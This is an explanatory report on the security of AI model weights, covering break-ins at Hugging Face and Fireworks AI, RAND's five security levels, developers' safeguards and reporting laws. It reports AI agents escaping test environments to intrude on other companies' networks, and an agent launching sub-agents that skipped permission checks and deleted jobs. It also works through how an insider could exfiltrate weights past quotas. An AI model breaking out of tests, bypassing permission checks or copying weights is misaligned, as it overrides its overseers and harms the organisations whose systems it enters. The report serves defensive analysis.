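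David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that unauthorised access "was bound to happen". He pointed out that although Anthropic had limited the preview to about 40 companies, thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, because the group's success shows that the access controls were weak, but not that any state used the same weakness, let alone obtained the weights.

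### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores both public and private models, so an intruder could in principle take weights belonging to many developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The intruder also moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend.

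Hugging Face did not mention private model files in its disclosure. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, but this does not rule out copying of private ones, which would leave the files unchanged. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected any customers' or partners' data. OpenAI (2026) published its own statement on 21 July and added on 29 July that it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to confirm what its models had done on Hugging Face's network and how they had affected other companies. The two companies' July statements confirm access to datasets and credentials but do not establish that the agents copied anyone's private weights.

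Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the agents had also reached a testing environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider. Modal's chief technology officer described the environment as a place for running code, so it seems an unlikely place to store models.

The agents had enough time to copy any weights they might have found. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 21.6 TB in 48 hours, enough for ten copies of a 2 TB model. The best evidence of whether they did copy weights would be records of outgoing traffic and of who opened which files. Stolen credentials make the file records harder to interpret, because a request made with a valid credential can look normal.

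Hugging Face had good logs and used them well. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security signals, connected several of them and raised the alarm. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved. It estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused the job because the logs were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems a second time. The response may still have lagged behind the alarm. Afterwards Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response.

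Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the logs. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts the delay from the weekend of the attack. OpenAI had reasons to come forward, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would have had no reason to identify itself.

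### Incomplete models at Fireworks AI

The breach at Fireworks AI is the nearest thing to a confirmed theft of language-model weights by an outside intruder. Fireworks, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) follows the company's public bulletins. In the first, the company reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It did not report access to incomplete models until 9 November, after it had brought in investigators from Palo Alto Networks.

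*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the wider incident as theft. The attacker seems likely to have copied the model files too, though having access to them does not prove it. Fireworks did not name the models or say how much of them the attacker had reached, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone now has a working model.

Weights were probably not the main target. Fireworks linked the activity to LLMjacking, in which groups seek credentials and computing time, and this group may have taken the incomplete models along with everything else. A second intrusion, on 24 October, fits this pattern. The attacker reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider and ran an unauthorised workload there. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in the article that Claims Journal carried, that this breach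 involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

If the incomplete models were checkpoints, they might not have had a watermark, because a developer may mark only the finished model. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good as the final version. A custody record would still show which customers' checkpoints were on which machines, and so whom Fireworks needed to warn.

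Those warnings arrived at very different times. Uber was warned within three days of the discovery. Notion, which makes productivity software, was warned on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed customer data. The attacker had read Uber's drivers' licence data using valid credentials that belonged to Fireworks, without triggering any of Uber's alerts.

### Why silence is weak evidence

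As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the complete weights of a leading closed language model, but such a theft could have happened without becoming public. The leaks of NovelAI's models, LLaMA and Miqu became known because somebody put the files online. A state or competitor that steals weights has no reason to do that, since publishing them would give the model to rivals and warn the victim, who might then fix the security hole before the thief could steal the next version.

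An intelligence agency could also run a stolen model on an isolated network, where outsiders could not test it. A company that sold access to a stolen model would expose the model's answers to customers, and the original developer could test those answers with a query fingerprint.

Victims may not notice, either. Google had records of Ding's uploads for more than a year before it looked at them, though it had far more security staff than most AI start-ups. Fireworks found its intruder quickly but took another 34 days to announce that the intruder had reached model weights, among other things. If it had closed its investigation after the first bulletin, the public record would show no access to models.

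A company that notices a theft may keep it quiet, as OpenAI did with the break-in at its forum. OpenAI's reason was that no customer information was involved, which would also be true of a theft of weights, since weights belong to the developer. The law can require a company to report a theft, but only if the company has found it.

A short calculation shows how much the chance of disclosure matters. Let p be the probability, before hearing any news, that somebody has stolen a particular model, and let q be the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. If there has been no news, the probability of a theft becomes

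p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q).

Suppose p is 20 per cent and no theft has been reported. The estimate would fall to about 2 per cent if nine in ten thefts became public, but only to about 18 per cent if one in ten did. Nobody knows q, the share of thefts that become public, and it surely varies with the thief. It is high for a protester who wants attention and probably very low for a state.

The lack of public reports is some evidence that no serious theft has happened, because many people at a large developer would hear about one, and the forum intrusion shows that they sometimes talk to reporters. But that story took 15 months to come out, and at the current pace of AI development, a model stolen 15 months ago may already be several generations old.

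## RAND's five security levels for stored weights

Most of the known leaks and break-ins exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as a download link that worked for anyone or upload logs that nobody read. In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by strength and defined a security level meant to protect a developer against each, from SL1 for amateurs to SL5 for the best-resourced states.

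### How RAND built the scale

The report has six authors, five from RAND and one, Dan Lahav, from the company Pattern Labs. They relied mainly on interviews with 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31). The interviewees were six national-security officials, six specialists from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The authors also used academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

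From this material they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical intrusion; supply-chain attacks; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. They included an attack if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

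The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They usually assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a developer worried only about criminals could disregard them. Other attacks are feasible for almost anyone. RAND mentions, for example, a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

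These scores largely determined the levels. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Each score describes a single operation, so even an unlikely attack becomes a concern if attackers keep trying. RAND believes the leading cyber powers can mount over a hundred standard operations a year, though not all against the same developer.

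### From SL1 to SL5

RAND calls the attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that mark the step |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access control, an access log, basic encryption |
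| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, searches for stray copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, encryption during use, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
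| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network or a sealed device, nobody alone with the system, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

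An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. The number of layers rises with the security level because stronger attackers are more likely to have zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. One zero-day might defeat one layer, but at SL5 an attacker would need to get through eight.

Developers can encrypt weights on a disk or during a transfer, but a processor has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the weights during use by decrypting and processing them inside a secure area of the hardware. RAND recommends that this area run only approved, signed code and release only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step for weight security. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for production, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical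 attacks.

### An employee who tries to copy a checkpoint

A researcher with read access to a model still in training might decide to take a checkpoint to a new employer. A checkpoint with a trillion weights would take up 2 TB.

At SL1 she would probably succeed. The developer encrypts the weights and restricts access to certain groups, but she belongs to one of those groups. SL1 relies on employees to keep sensitive data inside the company. A log records which account opened the weights and when, but her entry might look like routine work, and the security team isn't required to audit the logs until it discovers a breach.

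SL2 makes an insider's copy easier to find. The weights must be kept only on servers, so a copy on her laptop breaks the rules. The developer must either block forbidden copies or regularly search its network for them. A search might find a copy she left on another of the company's servers, but not one that has already left the network. She cannot edit the log afterwards, which does more to help an investigator than to stop her from taking the weights. RAND notes that SL2 does not cover insider threats, and that they are among the biggest risks for a system at this level.

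At SL3 she loses her read access. RAND suggests three ways for researchers to work with weights that they cannot simply copy:

- They can use a few functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like in an environment that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

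Only 50 people may use the isolated network, and only 20 may make copies of the weights. The developer records each full copy, which several people, including a senior executive, must approve.

If the researcher chose the second option, she might have a quota of 1 GB a month, the figure in RAND's example. Even if she shrank the checkpoint to 4 bits per weight, or 500 GB, she would need almost 42 years to copy it out. But RAND's example allows for 50 accounts with quotas, which together could copy it out in ten months. The quota therefore works well against one dishonest employee but less well against an intruder who controls many accounts. SL3 adds automatic alerts for unusual traffic, which might catch either.

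SL3 includes background checks, repeated screening of people with access to the weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. RAND also suggests leaving fake weights on a server that nobody has reason to access, so that any access raises an alarm, although many experts think such decoys are ineffective.

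SL4 protects the weights with hardware that an employee cannot reprogram. The weights are kept in a physically separate setup, and the data its connections can send out in a year is limited to a small share of the weights' size. RAND suggests 5 per cent. Any change an employee proposes to the code that handles the weights waits at least a day so that others can block it. The logs go to a separate system over a one-way link, and any unfamiliar interaction raises an alert. Employees cannot bring phones or USB sticks near the machines, and even with an accomplice, an employee cannot reach the machines without further approval.

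At SL5 she is never alone with the system. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and no more than 50 GB may leave in a month. That limit is surprisingly loose for a model this size, because it allows 600 GB a year, which is more than the size of the 4-bit copy. Preventing the theft would therefore depend mainly on the people who approve transfers and on SL4's tighter cap for network connections.

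RAND's alternative for SL5 is a sealed device designed to run and fine-tune the model without being able to output its weights. The idea comes from hardware security modules, which guard encryption keys in a similar way. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

### Keeping track of copies without marking them

RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 attack vectors, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. From SL2 upwards, it considers it critical to bring all copies together on a limited number of monitored systems. At SL2, researchers may still make unregistered copies, so RAND calls for searches to find them. From SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and learns of each new authorised copy when someone asks for approval. These approvals provide most of a custody record, but they omit copies made by getting round the rules.

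The five levels don't include a watermark, a fingerprint or any other mark in the weights. RAND limited its report to preventing theft and did not cover how to respond afterwards. If the researcher's checkpoint appeared online, the logs could show who had opened the weights and the approvals could show where the official copies were, but the unmarked file would not show which copy had leaked.

The higher levels also rule out the arrangements that led to the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. At SL4, outsiders may never have access to the weights, so a developer could not email download links to universities or send files to early customers. RAND considers models that run on a customer's premises, but at SL5 expects them to run inside sealed devices. RAND gives developers at lower levels that send out ordinary files no advice on telling one customer's copy from another's.

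### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that no developer could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, sets out what a developer would have to start preparing now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies, and it wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 of the draft, dated March 2026 and published in May, covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips.

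The threat model assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That makes disconnecting the model from the internet more plausible than for a company that depends on a public chatbot. The threat model also includes AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, but this version has no defences specific to them.

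The company's SL5 network has no connection to the outside. It contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave stays within one site and has no direct network link to any other. Hardware limits how much data can leave. The machines inside run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively, so the researcher in the example could not open a session and copy files.

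The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with radio shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Staff fall into five clearance levels, and only those at the top level may enter unescorted. At least two authorised people must always be present. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must have top clearance.

Dual approval would give an investigator some names, but the draft includes neither watermarking nor a register of weight copies. It does call for companies to have an inventory of suppliers and a record of which version of the screening software checked which outside data. A register of copies would take far less time to set up than a shielded building, so Thiergart and colleagues may have left it for a later version.

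A register would be particularly useful under this standard because people must carry copies between sites. The limited connection out of an enclave is too slow for a full set of weights, so the weights have to travel on encrypted physical media, and each disk is a copy outside any enclave. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" on such transfers but do not specify a record of where each disk has been.

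### Expert judgement and the cost of isolation

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND did not compare thefts at companies with stronger and weaker security, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attacks, so some scores may reflect only a few opinions. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked at leading AI companies, which had a reason to prefer cheaper measures because they would have to pay for them. Lahav is now chief executive of Irregular, a security firm, which has a reason to prefer thorough measures. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* presents the framework as a way to help AI companies' security teams.

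The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND concedes much of this. It presents the levels as a starting point, says explicitly that they are not a standard companies must comply with, and asks for corrections. It also argues that relying only on known attacks would be worse. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a good reason to ask experts, but it also makes their answers hard for outsiders to check.

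RAND also simplifies by placing all attackers on a single scale. OC3 includes both disgruntled employees and criminal hacking groups, although an employee may have a key to the building but no hacking skills. RAND argues that robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, so SL3 includes the measures for both.

A more practical objection is that tight security hinders research. Much popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, which SL3 already forbids. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. In *Security*, a talk given a year before the draft standard came out, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing up information as strictly as secret US programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity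 costs". She also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

RAND says better interfaces reduce the conflict, because researchers can do more of their work without being able to copy anything. The draft standard applies the same idea to whole networks. AI-run experiments take place outside the enclaves, and staff can work from remote offices that meet the same physical requirements. Training one model across several sites remains a problem, and Thiergart and colleagues say it may be infeasible. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry each day's updates between sites on physical media.

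Security probably conflicts less with productivity for weights than for research ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to the techniques behind AI models. They expect stronger protection to reduce productivity more for these techniques, because ideas spread through conversations, documents and people's memories, while a developer can keep weights in one place. Their report renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights) and leaves each organisation to decide which level is worthwhile.

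### Whether weights in use can be kept from a state

A developer that uses its model every day has to decrypt the weights somewhere, buy hardware and employ people. A state with a billion dollars and years to work could bribe an engineer, tamper with a chip before delivery or use a flaw that nobody else knows about, and only one of these attempts has to succeed. The state can also send in the police or the army if the company is on its territory. A company that finds full isolation too expensive may adopt something weaker and still call it SL5.

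In 2024, RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It also thought developers would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, and whether chips with the necessary protections will arrive in time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated.

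Better hardware is the most promising way to protect weights from top-tier attackers, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls one of the hardest problems in AI security. The agenda proposes hardware-enforced custody of the weights, an idea close to RAND's sealed device. Such a device would leave a thief fewer places to attack, but the developer would still have to trust whoever designed and built it.

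In her 2025 talk Thiergart estimated, without public data, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the effort to reach SL5 was about three years late but could still succeed. At the very least, she argued, it would make attacks much more expensive. That seems a better argument for SL5 than a promise to keep every state out. If a theft takes two years instead of two months, the developer may have replaced the model long before the thief gets it. The delay helps much less if the stolen model is dangerous in itself, because it can do just as much harm after it has been replaced.

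## How developers say they guard weights and what the law requires

RAND's levels are not binding, so each developer decides which attackers to defend against. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its choice. It calls its strongest current safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 does not cover the same attackers as RAND's similarly named SL3.

### Who ASL-3 is meant to stop

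Anthropic introduced the safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describing them as a precaution in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established this. Someone who stole the weights could ask the model for such help without Anthropic's filters or monitoring.

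Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" here means activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. The goal excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

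It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, regardless of skill. ASL-3 would therefore not cover the researcher who tries to take a checkpoint to a new employer, although RAND designed SL3 to stop people like her. Anthropic added this exclusion to its policy on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3.

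Despite the exclusion, she is not free to copy the files. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This stops an intruder who has taken over one account, but it is weaker against a researcher with a good work reason to ask, because her colleague would probably approve.

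Two-party control was one of more than 100 new measures. Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on staff computers, required cryptographic signatures on changes to important code, and set up decoys, which many of RAND's experts had thought ineffective. It capped outgoing data but described the caps as preliminary. It expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very hard to take the weights unnoticed, so the caps of May 2025 were presumably still too high for that. Security and related jobs accounted for 5.2 per cent of its staff, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent it had planned for.

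### Fewer fixed rules in February 2026

Anthropic says that until 2026 its policy called for a specific set of stricter safeguards, including safeguards against the theft of weights, if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, kept the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as descriptions but dropped the lists of required controls because the company had found them "overly rigid".

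That complaint is fair from a security team, because a list written in 2023 may make the team spend time on the wrong threat. But an outsider can check whether a company has followed a list much more easily than whether it is "highly protected against most attackers," which a company can sincerely believe about itself and be wrong.

In its risk report of the same month Anthropic did name ten controls that it was using. Most were familiar from 2025. Some of the others address weaknesses that earlier thieves exploited:

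- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud accounts with special privileges must log in again every hour.
- Technical restrictions prevent anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area.
- Sensitive systems reject a request from an unapproved network location, even if it comes with valid credentials.

The last of these would have made a link like the one in the LLaMA torrent, which worked from anywhere, useless to strangers. It would do less against an intruder already inside the network, like the one at Fireworks AI.

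Anthropic wrote that defending against states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, Anthropic says that no leading developer can withstand such attackers. The second report lists the same ten controls and attaches caveats to six of them, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not reveal which six controls they concern. It is sensible to hide weak points from attackers, but the redactions also prevent readers from knowing, for example, whether two-party approval covers every copy of the weights or only most of them.

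The commentary also reports that Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as the company closes the legitimate ways to access a model's abilities. If Anthropic checks customers' identities and makes distillation harder, a competitor that would once have collected Claude's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

### The changes of 2026

Anthropic began a larger effort in early April 2026, before the July incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company decided in the spring that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". Its new model Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running more AI agents than its access controls could handle.

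The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, unless somebody has approved the connection. In 2025 it had described only a cap on how fast data could leave. The default block is a much better starting point, though an intruder can still try to use an approved connection.

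Anthropic says in the post that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they took place in an outside company's test environment where someone had left internet access open. But the company now lists its own models among the threats to its systems. A model that can break out of a test could in principle copy weights, and it would already be inside the network.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that shows how an AI agent's activity might go unseen. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. If the agent had copied files instead, nothing would have been missing, and only the network controls could have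 raised an alarm.

Anthropic changed its plans for full isolation twice during the year. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic mostly used the prototype to measure how much isolation slows people down, and had not given it matching physical protection. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to finish a strong majority of a wider list of improvements, which now includes the physical security of data centres.

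In August, about a week before Anthropic's post, OpenAI also set out plans to improve security around the kind of model involved in its own incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. These plans mainly concern models getting out of test environments rather than people getting in to take the weights, though limits on outgoing traffic help with both.

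### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Chinese developers

OpenAI gave its clearest account of how it stores weights in June 2024, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It said that several people had to approve access to stored research weights, and that its research systems could connect only to a fixed list of internet addresses. If that was accurate, OpenAI blocked outgoing traffic by default more than two years before Anthropic described doing so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security before release for models that reach the "High" level of dangerous ability, and during development too for those that reach "Critical".

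Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends protection at roughly SL2 for models that could help people cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets for future models, and the framework does not show that Google has reached any of them. The company also argues that the highest levels make sense only if the whole field adopts them. This argument has some merit, because an attacker can steal a similar model from whichever developer has the weakest security.

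Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, two years after LLaMA leaked, is looser. If Meta judges that a model poses a critical risk, it will stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The second condition gives Meta wide discretion over how much protection to provide.

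Chinese developers have published much less about how they store weights. One likely reason is that several of them release the weights of their best models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, so they need to keep the weights secret only until then. An exception is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It proposes measures for developers to secure their models but does not describe what any company does.

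### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything above is the developers' own account. Anthropic does hold security certificates such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which outside auditors check that a company has suitable controls and follows them. These audits do not show that the controls would stop a particular class of attacker. Anthropic also had outsiders audit its first design for ASL-3. They made "important suggestions", which the company did not describe.

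The most informative outside test was of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. None of the companies appears to have published a comparable test of weight storage, which would be far more informative than a list of controls.

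Later reviews have focused on the July incidents. METR has published a review of OpenAI's, and Anthropic said at the end of August that it was planning one with METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review of risk reports, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request a review of the August report had not done so.

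Members of Congress have also asked whether Anthropic would notice a breach. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they point out that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members concluded that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Those systems were monitoring tests run by outside partners, which Anthropic admits it had neglected, and its network alarms around the weights may be much better. Still, Anthropic found these incidents only after a competitor's announcement, which gives little reason to trust that it would detect other kinds of breach.

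In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a model's weights are at most as secure as the company whose machines hold them. Anthropic's models, he said, run on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, but if an executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the inference servers.

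Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 applied without exception to every environment where the models ran. He later pointed to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed about the exclusion and thought that people with authorised access at a partner company counted as insiders. Habryka found this reading strained and estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought it would be quite difficult for anyone else there to take them.

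Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. His objection to the wording doesn't depend on that estimate. A promise to keep out corporate spies is much weaker if it doesn't cover the spies with the easiest access, and a reader of the policy could not have known whether Anthropic meant to include them. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version. Three months later the risk report still defined sophisticated insiders by access to systems and left open whether cloud staff counted.

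The best public estimate of the security level developers have actually reached is still Thiergart's from 2025, which put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic's later admissions fit that estimate reasonably well. The company claims protection against most of the attackers that SL3 covers, but not against insiders with access, and it does not claim to have reached SL4.

### Europe's code of practice

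The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for them and their physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

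"Adequate" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice, which they finished in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs has an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that their security is adequate.

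A signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop, including both insiders and non-state outsiders. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's security goal, which excludes employees who have access to the weights, unless the company sets a stricter goal for Europe. The signatory must then encrypt the weights, control who can reach them and screen staff, or achieve the same ends by other means. These duties end once it publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

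The code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, and whether a person or the model itself moves them. A signatory has five days from learning of the breach to send the EU's AI Office a first report. Fireworks took 34 days to announce that an intruder had reached incomplete models, but a similar delay would not necessarily break this rule, because the five days start only when the developer finds out. The duty also falls on a model's developer, and Fireworks hosts other companies' models.

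### California, New York and the abandoned export rule

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, which gives the company's promises some legal force but also gives the company a reason to promise little. Anthropic now has a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

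All developers covered by SB 53 must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a government stole a leading model's weights and used the model for espionage, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision.

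The condition also makes the duty to report depend on where the model came from. Suppose a developer's model has been stolen, and criminals use an AI model in an attack on a hospital in which a patient dies. The developer must report to California if the criminals used the stolen copy, but not if they used an open model with similar abilities. The developer may have no way to find out which model they used.

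The reporting requirements in New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that covered the theft or accidental release of weights whenever it clearly raised the risk of serious harm. The governor then negotiated changes that made the law similar to California's, including a focus on leaks that injure someone. The main difference is New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

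In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule adding the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to its list of controlled exports. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to much of the world. The rule was due to apply from 15 May, but on 13 May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

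| Rule | Who it binds | Which leaks a company must report | Deadline | Marks or custody records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with models above about 10^25 operations | Any exfiltration of weights that amounts to a serious breach | 5 days | No marks; a register of where weights are stored |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Theft of or unauthorised access to weights that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Neither |
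| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Neither |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Nobody, since the government does not enforce it | None; it concerned export licences | None | Neither |

The leak of LLaMA would not have triggered any of these duties. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

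6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That works out to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, an eighteenth of the European threshold. Legislators set the thresholds to cover models that might be dangerous in themselves, and a smaller model can leak without anyone having to tell a regulator.

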